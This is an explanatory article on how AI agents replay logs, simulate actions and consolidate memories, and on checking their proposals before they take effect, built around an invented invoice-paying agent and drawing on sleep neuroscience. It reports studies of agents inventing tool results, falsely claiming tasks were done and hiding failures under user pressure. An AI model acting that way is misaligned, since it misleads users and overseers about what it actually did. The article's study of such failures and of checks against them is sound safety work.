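# Checking what AI agents replay, simulate and remember before they act on it

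## What it means for an agent to replay, simulate and consolidate

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and observing their results. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that produces text, and act by calling tools such as a database search, an email client or a payment system. When they are not acting, some agents now also go back over records of past tasks (replay), predict what an action would do without taking it (simulation), and rewrite their memories between sessions (consolidation). Each of these activities can produce something that later changes the world, such as a payment or a rule about payments, and some designs let these outputs take effect only after a check.

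In an invented example, an agent reads a small company's supplier invoices during the day, matches them to orders and pays them. At night it goes through last week's log and finds that one supplier, Norvik Packaging, sent two invoices for €1,240 on Tuesday and two for €860 on Friday. It infers that Norvik always bills twice. It simulates cancelling the second invoice, gets a good result, and stores a rule to cancel the second invoice whenever Norvik sends two for the same amount. The rule may save the company money, but it may also be wrong, because Norvik might ship each order in two equal halves and bill for each half.

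### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Each turn begins with an observation, such as the text of a new invoice. The language model reasons about it, usually by writing out intermediate steps, and then names a tool and its inputs, for example a search for the matching order. The software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, which becomes the next observation. The cycle repeats until the agent completes the task or, as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) adds, reaches a limit on how long it may run.

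*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model. The model proposes actions. The harness selects what the model sees, executes the actions, keeps records between steps and verifies results. An action the model has written down doesn't happen until the harness executes it, so the harness can still hold it back.

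How much that matters depends on the action. A read-only action retrieves information from the environment, while a write action changes it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a test of memory in personal assistants, gives its agents 51 tools that search and read records and 32 that create, update or delete them. Examples of write actions in *LedgerAgent* (2026) include issuing a refund, changing a reservation and modifying an account, some of which cannot be undone.

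In practice, distinguishing tools that only read from tools that can write depends partly on trust. Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers label a tool read-only, and its specification assumes that an unlabelled tool may write and destroy data. The label is only a hint, because a dishonest developer can apply it to a tool that deletes files. A designer who needs a guarantee has to get it from network controls or an isolated environment. Even a tool that only reads can be dangerous, for example when an agent that can search email can also send what it finds to a stranger.

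Agents also see less of the world than people at a desk do. *ComplexMCP* (2026) models the loop as a partially observable process, in which the agent receives observations but never the full state behind them. A grounded fact is one the agent has from such an observation, rather than from a prediction or a guess. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to refund a duplicate charge, C2. If the agent has looked up only another charge, C1, it has no grounded fact about C2, even if the two amounts match and the refund turns out to be correct. Similarly, the invoice agent has observed two pairs of equal invoices, but it has not observed that either pair contains a duplicate.

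### Replay, simulation and consolidation

Replay, simulation and consolidation can all run offline, meaning that no write action reaches the real environment while they run. Offline here does not mean disconnected from the internet, so the agent may still look things up.

A trajectory is the record of what an agent saw, did and was told during a task. Replaying it means going through that record again, either to learn from it or to test something on it. The result may be a pattern, a lesson, a test score or an improved way of acting. Replay has the same weaknesses as the record. One week may not be typical, and a log often mixes observations with the agent's own remarks, so a remark like "probably a duplicate" can later be mistaken for a finding. A record also covers only the actions that the agent took. Nobody cancelled a Norvik invoice last week, so replaying that week cannot show how Norvik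 would respond to a cancellation.

Simulation fills that gap by predicting what an action would do in a given situation, without taking the action in the real environment. The predictor is a world model, which engineers may program by hand or train from data. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) gives the classical definition as ŝₜ₊₁ = WM(sₜ, aₜ), where the world model WM computes an estimate ŝ of the next state from the state s and the action a at time t. A sequence of these steps is a rollout. Simulation is useful because real trials are slow, expensive and hard to run in parallel, and a wrong submission or deletion may be permanent. But the estimate may be false. Each step in a rollout starts from the previous estimate, so an early error carries forward, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong predictor can be worse than none.

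Neither replay nor simulation is better in general. *Modelling the Control of Offline Processing with Reinforcement Learning* (Spens, Burgess and Behrens, 2025) compared real and generated experience in small experiments. In one, a program had to find its way through a six-by-six maze that kept changing, with only 50 recorded runs to learn from. It did better by learning how the maze worked and practising on simulated runs than by replaying the recorded ones. On an image-sorting task with examples from all ten classes, training on stored images gave higher accuracy than training on generated ones (41.1% against 35.5%). When the program met only two classes at a time, generated images gave the higher accuracy (30.7% against 17.1%), because the generator could still produce classes that had dropped out of recent experience.

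Consolidation rewrites many recorded experiences into fewer, more general memories. For example, a week of log entries becomes one line about Norvik. The agent can use that line next month without rereading the log, but the line may leave out the dates, the invoice numbers, and the fact that the pattern rests on two cases. Consolidation can also merge things that should stay separate, such as two suppliers with similar names.

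### What they are not

A model that writes out its reasoning also works things through before acting. But ordinary step-by-step reasoning draws on the text in front of the model and ends in the next message or tool call. It does not revisit a separate store of trajectories, and it need not produce a prediction that could later be checked against the real outcome. The distinction is blurred, though, because a model that reasons that the supplier will complain if the agent cancels the invoice is running a small simulation, with itself as the world model.

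Summarising a long conversation more closely resembles consolidation. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a task outgrows that limit, the harness may replace the early part with a summary so that the task can continue. Guo and colleagues list managing this text and storing lasting records as separate functions of the harness. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) also distinguishes memory systems that update during a session or immediately after it, as many do, from offline consolidation. The former use only that session as evidence, while offline consolidation works on memories from many sessions and can consult the raw trajectories behind them. A bad rule in the memory store can affect every later task that retrieves it, whereas a bad summary spoils only the current task.

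Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If the invoice agent remembers Norvik next Monday, it is because the harness has added a line of text to the input of an unchanged model. An accountant can read, correct or delete that line, but there is no such line in altered weights. Replay and simulation can also supply training data, as they did in the maze experiment, and the result is then a changed model instead of a note.

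### Proposal, check and commit

Anything that offline work produces is a proposal until it takes effect. To commit a proposal is to let it take effect. A check is any test that a proposal must pass before it is committed, whether a person, a program or another model runs the test.

An agent can propose an action, a plan, a policy or a memory. An action is a single step, such as cancelling one invoice. A plan is a series of actions, such as asking Norvik for a credit note, waiting for the answer, then cancelling the invoice. A policy is a general way of choosing actions in any situation, such as a retrained model that treats every supplier's invoices differently. The rule about Norvik is an example of a memory. Committing an action means executing it, committing a policy means deploying it, and committing a memory means storing it for use.

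A safeguard that checks only write actions would miss the memory of the rule, because storing it moves no money and changes no record outside the agent. The harm comes on Monday, when two genuine invoices arrive and the agent proposes to cancel one of them because of the rule. The table shows what the agent does during the night and on that Monday.

| Step | How an error could enter | Where a check could sit |
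|---|---|---|
| Replay last week's log | The log lacks the delivery notes, which the agent never opened | Compare the log with the company's order and delivery records |
| Infer that Norvik always bills twice | Two cases become "always" | Apply the rule to last year's invoices and count the genuine bills it would have cancelled |
| Simulate the cancellation | The simulation takes the second bill to be a duplicate, so it predicts no complaint | Look up whether one delivery or two took place |
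| Store the rule | The wording drops the dates and the doubt, and the predicted lack of complaints reads like experience | Have a person or a program compare the rule with the log entries behind it before it enters the store |
| Cancel an invoice on Monday | The agent applies the rule to a genuine bill | Hold the cancellation until the invoice numbers match or an accountant approves |

The agent runs the simulation to check whether cancelling is safe, which it is if the second invoice is a duplicate. But a simulation that assumes the invoice is a duplicate will always show that cancelling is safe, so its result adds nothing to the evidence from the two pairs in the log. Checking the delivery notes would add evidence, and it requires only a read-only action.

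Checks are sometimes wrong too. Suppose Norvik sends a true duplicate with a typing error in the invoice number. A check that requires matching numbers stops the cancellation, and the company pays twice. Stopping a correct proposal in this way is a false rejection. Even a check that is never wrong takes time and computing power, and the accountant who approves every cancellation has less time for other work.

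### Where the ideas came from

The word "replay" comes from neuroscience. As a rat runs through a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain structure needed to form new memories of events, fire in a sequence that follows its path. During later rest or sleep, the same sequence can reappear, often much faster. *Challenges in replay detection by TDLM in post-encoding resting state* lists this faster speed among the features of replay in the strict sense.

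*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) contains the most influential explanation of what such reactivation might be for. The three researchers started from a puzzle about amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus and its surroundings wipes out recent memories but spares old ones, and in some severe human cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments on rats, damage within a day of an experience left the animals performing at chance, while later damage left much more of the memory intact. The memory had evidently changed in the meantime. This change was already known as "consolidation", but the researchers remarked that the word only labelled the phenomenon.

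In their explanation, the brain has two learning systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly because it has to find the structure that many experiences share, and because a network that absorbs a new item too quickly tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. The hippocampus therefore repeatedly reinstates recent memories in the neocortex, including during sleep, mixed in with other material, and each repetition slightly changes the neocortical connections. An agent that logs every invoice during the day and distils the log into a few rules each night works in roughly the same way.

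In 1990 and 1991, Richard Sutton presented Dyna, a family of agent designs that learn from both real experience and experience simulated by a learned world model. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* credits related work going back to 1981, but Dyna is the usual starting point for agents that combine the two.

Offline phases spread to language-model agents in 2025 and 2026. Sleep-time compute, proposed in 2025, has the model study past context between a user's sessions. *Auto-Dreamer* followed in May 2026. In the same month, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced "dreaming", a scheduled review of past sessions that changes an agent's memory either automatically or after the developer approves. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) goes further and argues that a recurring cycle of wake and sleep should replace the usual separation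 of training from use.

The vocabulary of sleep explains where these designs came from, but it is not evidence that they work, because a language model that edits a text file shares almost no machinery with a sleeping brain. The biology is also unsettled. *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation* reports that replay also occurs in quiet wakefulness, so sleep may not be indispensable. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) taught mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order, and found that replay of this skill continued in another part of the brain after the complete loss of the hippocampus. Researchers also disagree about what replay is for. Some think it updates estimates of which actions lead to reward, while Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as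 context-driven memory reactivation*, derive many of the same patterns from simple associations between experiences and their contexts.

Even a perfect analogy between animal and agent replay would imply risks as well as benefits. According to Zhou and colleagues, animal replay includes routes the animal never took, runs some sequences backwards and overrepresents striking events. These habits may help a rat learn a maze, but they would be errors in an overnight review of a company's invoices.

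## Why agents act on things that never happened, and the argument for a check

Agents doing ordinary work, with no overnight review, also act on things that never happened. The mistake can arise between one tool call and the next. Most of the measurements come from this setting, and they are the main evidence for checking what an agent proposes before it takes effect.

### Four kinds of unsupported action

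An invented observation is a tool result that the agent reports or uses although no tool returned it. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, give the example of an agent that looks up a bank balance. The tool reports success but returns the unreadable string "#Zx!!". The agent tells the customer that the balance is $4,182.30, when it should say that the lookup failed.

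An agent makes an unstated assumption when it fills a gap in what it has looked up with whatever is usually true. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent takes the names from the invitation and charges all of them, although one guest had cancelled by message. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists similar cases, such as a web agent that assumes a policy allows what it is about to do.

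A stale fact was true when the agent observed it but has since changed. In a test from *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026), a clinic moves a session to another location after the agent has read the page, and the agent chooses its appointment using the old location. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) describes how a stored note can also go stale. The note records which file contains a program's data loader. It becomes wrong when a programmer reorganises the code, but its wording is the same and a search of the memory still ranks it highly.

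In the last kind, an agent reports an intended outcome as achieved. An airline's agent tells a customer that it has changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the airline's database shows no such change. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success. It can also happen in the middle of a task. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, describe an agent that had to message two employees about their passwords. It tried to switch from its chat with Mike to one with Mark, but the screen still showed Mike's chat. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike.

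Some of these errors are easier to check for than others. An agent can find the new location by rereading the clinic's page, and the missing refund by checking the airline's database. The dinner guest's cancellation is harder to find, because nothing in the invitation gives the agent a reason to search the messages.

### How often it happens

Published rates for these failures range from about 0.1% to 85%. Much of the spread arises because some tests use ordinary situations and others use situations chosen to provoke failures.

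MIRAGE-Bench belongs to the second group. Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for moments where the agents tended to go wrong, such as after a failed click or when given an impossible request. They saved everything the agent had seen up to each moment, gave it to different models and asked for the next action. Another model then judged the responses. The models with complete results hallucinated in 29% to 44% of these moments, and in 41% to 65% of those where the user's goal was impossible. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the judge agreed with human reviewers only about three quarters of the time. The researchers also chose the moments for their difficulty, so the rates are a poor guide to how often agents hallucinate on an ordinary step.

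Models rarely invent data when their tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 tasks that required a tool, and the tool always returned a valid answer that contradicted what a model had probably memorised. The models added invented data in 0.1% to 2.4% of the tasks and made no valid tool call in 12% to 29%.

Sethi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 688 questions that it could answer only by using a tool, but the tool never returned anything usable. In 14.1% of cases, the model presented a made-up value as real or gave a false reason for withholding one. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but it happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and blacked out the value.

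*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models report a clearly announced failure honestly unless the user pushes them not to. The failure was visible in all 100 tasks, yet six models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses. These errors clustered in tasks where the user applied pressure. Among the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, also high when the user asked the model to hide the failure, and close to zero when the request was neutral.

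Agents often act too early as well. Lin and colleagues, whose example of the duplicate charge C2 appeared above, built a test of 656 cases in which a program records what an agent has looked up before it acts. The agents included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When agents acted in cases that called for one action, they did so before they had the required evidence 37% to 67% of the time. The researchers then made a decisive record unavailable to three of the agents, which still acted in about half of the runs. Some of these actions would have been correct. When agents waited for the evidence, they nearly always carried out the action properly, so the main weakness was deciding when to act.

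In Advani's data, 1,730 of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families failed. In 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all runs), the agent told the customer that the job was done. A model trained to reason at length before answering had the highest rate, at 79% of its failures. In its reasoning, it tended to explain why the action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. These false reports of success made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The telecom tasks differ in other ways too, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the lower rate.

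The closest available figure to an everyday rate comes from programming. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 tool calls by a coding agent and found that 9,595 (7.9%) relied on a false assumption, usually about whether a file existed or where a piece of code was. The rate was 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. Most of the sample came from failed runs, so the rate in normal use is probably nearer the lower figure.

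### Premise 1: offline thinking produces content that nobody observed

One of the five premises in the argument for a check is that what an agent simulates or infers goes beyond what it has observed. This is true almost by definition, since a simulated outcome is a prediction and a rule such as "Norvik always bills twice" covers more cases than the log it came from.

But whether an agent observed something is not a reliable test of whether it is true. An agent that adds up four invoices gets a correct total it never observed, while the clinic's old location was observed but is now out of date. A check that stopped everything unobserved would block sound inferences and let stale facts through. It makes more sense to check what evidence supports a write action and how old that evidence is.

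The agents in these tests were working in the ordinary loop, without replaying logs or rewriting memories. Their errors are a reason to check actions before they take effect, but don't show that offline thinking makes such errors more common.

### Premise 2: the model does not reliably tell the two apart

Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested this directly in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, using a task from human psychology. Six models worked through word pairs. The researchers supplied both words in some pairs, and the model came up with the second word in others. The models always recognised their own words when asked about a pair straight away. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly attributed 66.4% of the words they had been given and 47.6% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. Without feedback on their answers, the figure for their own words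 fell to 38.5%, so they usually credited the researchers with words they had made up. An agent that makes the same mistake with its log will treat its own guess as something a customer said or a tool returned.

These were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and they were tested on word pairs, which are very different from invoices. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) comes closer to agents at work. It collected 100 cases in which agents in a simulated household had ignored a new observation, and questioned the underlying models about the state of the house at each stage. After acting, the models gave a confident but false answer about the result, and they did not change it when the new observation contradicted it.

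One objection to adding a check is that the problem is mostly one of labelling, which is far easier to fix. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked, and dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Zhu and colleagues had models fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation and next action), and false success fell from 22.8% to 0.8%. These are large effects for a few lines of text, but they depend on the model having some sign that a result is missing or damaged. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) points out that tool results under the Model Context Protocol have no field to mark them as partial, so an agent that receives 100 of a company's 300 invoices may see nothing wrong. Zhu and colleagues also tested only failed tools, so their results don't show whether the four fields would make a model doubt good data.

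Stronger models might remove the need for a check. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It gave models of different sizes an outdated note with the correct value beside it. The two smallest models followed the outdated value half the time, and the two larger ones almost never did. Kadu and colleagues changed an insurance policy's payment limit while agents were handling a claim. Claude Opus 5 looked at the policy again without prompting and approved the right amount in all 10 cases. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model, approved the right amount in one of 10 cases, or nine of 10 when the screen showed the current policy again.

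Yet in the clinic test Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks. It succeeded in two when given a reminder to check the original page, with a link, and in 15 when the new location was displayed. The same model can therefore recheck reliably in one program and not at all in another, and a developer may not know which to expect.

Agents may also act wrongly even when they can judge an action correctly. Lin and colleagues asked three agents whether a proposed action should go ahead, and the agents were right at least 95% of the time. When the same agents had to investigate and act in matching cases, they succeeded at most 52% of the time. This suggests that a separate checking step matters more than a separate model, since the agent may already be able to spot the error if made to look for it.

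### Premise 3: some actions are hard to undo

Nobody can unsend Mark's password. A payment to the wrong account may be recoverable, but only with the recipient's help. In these cases a check has to come before the action.

Most of what agents do can be corrected if it goes wrong. Many of the bad calls that Shan and colleagues counted just fail, as when the agent asks for a file that isn't there and gets an error message. Recovering took a median of three further steps and 22,400 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. Programmers can also reverse a bad edit because they keep earlier versions of their code. In such settings it may be better to let the agent try and correct any mistakes afterwards. The argument for a check therefore applies only to a minority of actions, mainly payments, deletions and messages to other people.

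An action that is easy to undo can also do lasting harm if nobody notices the mistake. The airline could issue the missing $686 refund in a minute, but its agent has told the customer that the money is on its way, and the case looks closed. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) similarly argues for checking before acting, because an error can be repaired afterwards only if it is noticed, and some failures give no sign.

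### Premise 4: a check can catch a useful share of the errors

StateMirror, a program that Shan and colleagues built, checks a proposed tool call without running it. It lists the conditions the call depends on, such as a file existing or a module containing a certain name, and looks each of them up in the real project. On 2,508 calls that experts had labelled, it caught 1,011 of 1,401 bad ones (72%) and wrongly flagged 64 of 1,107 good ones (5.8%). Three language models given a summary of the project did worse, catching 45% to 54% of the bad calls and wrongly flagging 17% to 39% of the good ones. A check seems to work much better when it can inspect the environment than when it has to rely on a description.

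A check's usefulness also depends on what it looks for. In the dinner example, an agent could confirm the amount of the bill and the names on the invitation and still make the wrong charge. Oh and colleagues therefore had the agent list specific ways its action might be wrong, then look for evidence of each. On the harder tasks in a set of simulated phone and web apps, this raised the success rate from 58.4% to 84.7%. A rival method that looked for supporting evidence reached 69.8% at best.

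*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on planning problems in which a program could verify every step. Adding a critic, a model that reviews the agent's proposals, did not improve on the basic agent loop. Adding a memory of lessons from earlier attempts didn't help either. The agents mostly acted without inspecting the current state, and the best of them solved 40% of the solvable problems.

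A bad check can be worse than no check if people trust it. Advani asked five language models to pick out false successes from transcripts of customer-service runs. The score is the probability that a judge finds a random false success more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65 under any instructions, even with the full specification of what the agent should have done. A confident closing message made the judges more likely to believe that the task was complete, whether or not it was. A company that relied on such a judge would therefore be more likely to approve a failed run when the agent sounded confident. The risk grows when the agent and its checker tend to miss the same errors.

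### Premise 5: the check costs less than the errors it prevents

Whether a check is worth having depends on six quantities. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the share of wrong proposals that the check catches, and H the harm that a wrong proposal does if it goes through. Let c be the cost of running the check, f the share of correct proposals that it stops (the false-rejection rate), and V the value lost when it stops one. The check pays when

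p·d·H > c + (1 − p)·f·V

The left side is the harm the check prevents on an average proposal. On the right, the company pays c for every check and also loses V whenever the check stops a correct proposal. A proposal is correct with probability 1 − p.

Suppose that one in ten of the invoice agent's proposals is wrong (p = 0.1). The check costs €1 per proposal (c = 1) and catches 60% of the wrong ones (d = 0.6), but it also stops 5% of the correct ones (f = 0.05), each of which would have been worth €40 (V = 40). If a wrong proposal does €200 of harm, the check prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = €12 of harm per proposal and costs 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 40 = €2.80. If a wrong proposal does only €10 of harm, the check prevents €0.60 at the same cost, and the company is better off without it. The check breaks even when a wrong proposal does about €47 of harm.

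The last two rows of the table show what happens when a stronger model makes one error in a hundred.

| Chance of error (p) | Harm (H) | Harm prevented | Cost of checking | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | €200 | €12.00 | €2.80 | Yes |
| 0.1 | €10 | €0.60 | €2.80 | No |
| 0.01 | €200 | €1.20 | €2.98 | No |
| 0.01 | €10,000 | €60.00 | €2.98 | Yes |

The objection about stronger models therefore holds only for small harms. If a wrong proposal does €200 of harm, the check costs more than it saves once fewer than about 2.5% of proposals are wrong. If the harm is €10,000, the check saves money until the error rate falls below 0.05%.

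In Shan and colleagues' sample, 7.9% of calls were bad, and recovering from an error used about 35,000 tokens on average. StateMirror catches 72% of bad calls, so it saves roughly 0.079 × 0.72 × 35,000 ≈ 2,000 tokens per call. It uses no tokens itself and typically takes 1.5 milliseconds. The best of the language-model judges catches 53%, which would save about 1,500 tokens per call, but it uses about 1,900 to read each call and typically takes 18 seconds. It therefore uses more tokens than it saves, even before counting the good calls it stops. These savings are only estimates, since one recovery can cover several bad calls and some runs never recovered. In a live trial on 79 tasks, StateMirror cut token use by 11.8%, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before.

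The formula needs accurate inputs, and p is especially hard to estimate. A company that took p from MIRAGE-Bench would use 0.3 or more and check everything, while one that took it from Soni's rate for working tools would use about 0.01 and check very little. It makes sense for a company to measure the error rate on its own tasks, separately for each type of action. V may also be smaller than it looks, because an agent can often supply more evidence and try again after a check stops a correct proposal.

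False confidence changes d. Suppose the company's accountant used to read every proposed cancellation and caught half of the wrong ones, but stops reading once the program is in place. The program catches 60%, so the company catches only 10 percentage points more than before. With €200 at stake, the added benefit is 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = €2, which is less than the €2.80 the check costs, unless the accountant's saved time makes up the difference. If the program caught only 40%, more errors would get through than before the company had the program.

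## Keeping predictions apart from observations and from the controls

Designers use two separations, which people often confuse, to keep these checks useful. Separation of effects means that nothing an agent does while simulating can reach the real environment. A check comes too late if the simulation has already changed something there. Separation of records means that the agent never stores a prediction as if it were an observation, since a check is worth little if it accepts the agent's own guesses as evidence.

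The invoice agent could keep its predictions apart from the controls but not from its observations, or the reverse. Suppose the company removes every payment and cancellation tool from the overnight run. The agent simulates cancelling Norvik's second invoice, the simulated supplier does not complain, and the agent writes "Norvik accepted the cancellation" in its notes. Nothing has reached Norvik, but on Monday the agent will treat the note as a record of a real event and cancel a genuine bill. Suppose instead that the agent labels every prediction correctly, but a developer has connected the simulation to the live accounting system by mistake. The simulated cancellation then cancels the real invoice, even though the notes correctly describe it as simulated.

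### Separating effects: the sleeping body

The best-known separation of effects occurs in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, when dreams are most frequent and vivid. One system in the brain drives movement while another keeps the muscles limp. *REM sleep behavior disorder* (Sobreira-Neto, Stelzer and colleagues, 2023) describes how the paralysis works. Neurons in the brainstem excite inhibitory neurons lower down, in the medulla, and these stop the motor neurons of the spinal cord from firing. The block is not quite complete, since even healthy sleepers twitch.

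When the chain breaks, animals move in their sleep. *Awake or Sleeping?* recounts that in the 1960s Jouvet damaged part of the brainstem in animals, which then ran, groomed themselves and chewed during REM sleep. In *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018) disabled only the inhibitory signals from the medulla in seven rats. The rats moved violently during REM sleep. They still entered it about 76 times a day, as often as five control rats did, and each episode was only slightly shorter. The mechanism that blocks movement therefore seems to be separate from whatever produces REM sleep, although other laboratories have silenced similar cells in mice without affecting muscle tone.

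People with REM sleep behaviour disorder punch, kick and shout while asleep, and when they wake, they describe a dream that matches the movements. In some of the studies that Sobreira-Neto and colleagues reviewed, 48% to 77% of cases involved an injury to the sleeper or a partner. The opposite failure is sleep paralysis, in which people wake up but their muscles stay paralysed. The software equivalent would be an invoice agent that still has no payment tool when it resumes work on Monday morning.

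### Separating effects in software

A program can achieve the same thing by leaving out the write tools. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's memory, divides the agent's work between a privileged scope, which may call any tool, and a quarantined scope, which can read the whole memory store but has no tools. A model working in the quarantined scope therefore cannot make a payment, whatever it concludes. For an overnight review, removing all tools is stricter than offering only those labelled read-only, since the labels are just hints.

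Another approach is to hold the agent's output in a staging area. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), each agent receives a limited slice of the system's state and returns a proposal, which changes that state only if a coordinating "meta-agent" commits it. Agents cannot see each other's proposals, so no agent can mistake another's pending proposal for something that has happened. If one agent proposes to mark an invoice as cancelled, another can learn of it only after the commit, and only if the invoice is in its own slice.

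Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026), in *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, stay closer to the biology. Their proposal, published in September 2026, is an architecture for machine consciousness in which the agent generates motor commands all the time and a gate weakens them:

m = (1 − g)·u

Here u is the command, m is what reaches the motors, and g runs from 0 (full action) to 1 (full suppression). The gate sets g to the larger of two values. One depends on what the agent is doing, and is high during imagination or sleep and low during exploration. The other rises with surprise, which is the gap between the predicted and observed states divided by the model's predicted uncertainty. Reflexes bypass the gate by setting g to 0. During sleep g is about 0.9, so a tenth of each command still reaches the motors, and the researchers hypothesise that this leakage seeds dreams.

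Grinberg and colleagues report no experiments with the gate, but they make predictions that others could test and promise code for toy versions. The gate would probably work better for controlling a robot's limbs than for managing a company's accounts, because a tenth of a motor command may be too weak to move an arm, whereas an agent cannot cancel a tenth of an invoice. If a developer took g = 0.9 to mean that each simulated cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of going through, an agent that simulated 20 cancellations would have an 88% chance of really cancelling at least one invoice.

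The surprise signal divides the gap by the predicted uncertainty, so when that uncertainty is high, even a large gap produces little surprise and the gate stays open. The design also lets commands through by default, so they still go through if the gate breaks, as in the sleep disorder. If the program that commits staged proposals breaks down, nothing happens, which is usually safer.

### Separating records

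Paralysis during sleep stops people from acting out their dreams and hurting a partner, but they can still later remember a dream as a real event. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* describes an influential theory that human memories carry no label of their source, so people infer it from cues that can mislead them, such as how much sensory detail a memory contains. In one experiment in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, the participants who wrongly thought they had seen a real image had reported more vivid imagery beforehand than the others.

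Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026), in *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, explain that the brain can confuse imagination with perception because it uses the same system for both. A separate system for imagination would prevent this, but it would have to duplicate everything that perception has learned about how the world behaves. The brain therefore has to work out whether a given pattern of activity came from outside. In most language-model agents, the same model likewise reads tool results and writes predictions, and both end up as text in the same input. But the harness receives tool results and model output through different channels, so unlike the brain, it can store them separately from the start.

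One way to do this is to restrict which components can write to the record. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), a critic judges whether each raw observation is sufficient, and a single component then enters the accepted ones in a ledger. If two observations conflict, both stay in the ledger, and the agent cannot answer until new evidence resolves the conflict. *LedgerAgent* is stricter about sources, and its ledger accepts only what successful read calls return. Even the confirmation that follows a write is excluded, so the agent has to read the data again to see what changed. Under that rule, the airline's agent could not have entered the $686 refund in its ledger without first finding it in the database.

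These ledgers don't include predictions, although predictions can greatly reduce how much an agent needs to observe. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to use predictions without trusting them.

### How Active Epistemic Control works

Active Epistemic Control (AEC) is a planning method for agents that do not know everything their plans depend on. A household robot told to cool an apple and put it in the microwave may not know where the apple is or whether the microwave is open. It can look, which is reliable but takes time, or use a world model to make an immediate prediction that may be wrong.

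The agent keeps two stores. The grounded store holds facts from its initial observation and later contact with the environment. Anything it has not observed counts as unknown, not as false. The belief store holds predictions, each with a measure of uncertainty. The agent also has candidate plans, and each plan lists its preconditions, the facts that must be true or false for it to work. The invoice agent might have one plan to cancel the second invoice, which requires that Norvik made only one delivery, and another to pay both, which requires two.

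The agent then takes the unknown preconditions one at a time. For each, a predictor estimates the probability μ that it is true and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. If μ is within a margin ε of 0.5, or if σ is above a threshold τ, the agent queries the environment and adds the answer to the grounded store. Otherwise it simulates the answer by rounding μ to "true" or "false", and adds the result to the belief store. The table shows the rule applied to invented values, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.2.

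| Precondition | μ | σ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second invoice is still unpaid | 0.97 | 0.05 | Predicts "true" and adds this to the belief store |
| Norvik made only one delivery | 0.55 | 0.10 | Looks it up, because μ is too close to 0.5 |
| The order was for a single shipment | 0.85 | 0.35 | Looks it up, because σ is too high |

After each answer or prediction, the agent discards the plans that were based on the opposite. If the delivery notes show two deliveries, it discards the plan to cancel. The process ends when no unknowns remain, the agent has used up its queries, or no plans are left.

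Predictions may depend only on grounded facts, never on other predictions. Without this rule, the invoice agent could guess that there was one delivery, conclude that the second invoice is a duplicate, and then treat that conclusion as evidence that there was one delivery. Following the rule in a language-model agent means keeping earlier guesses out of the predictor's input, which is hard if the harness passes on the whole conversation.

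Finally, a verifier checks the highest-scoring remaining plan using only the grounded store, so although predictions can eliminate a plan, they cannot get one approved. The verifier approves the plan if every listed precondition is in that store or follows from it by fixed rules, and if the steps fit together and lead to the goal.

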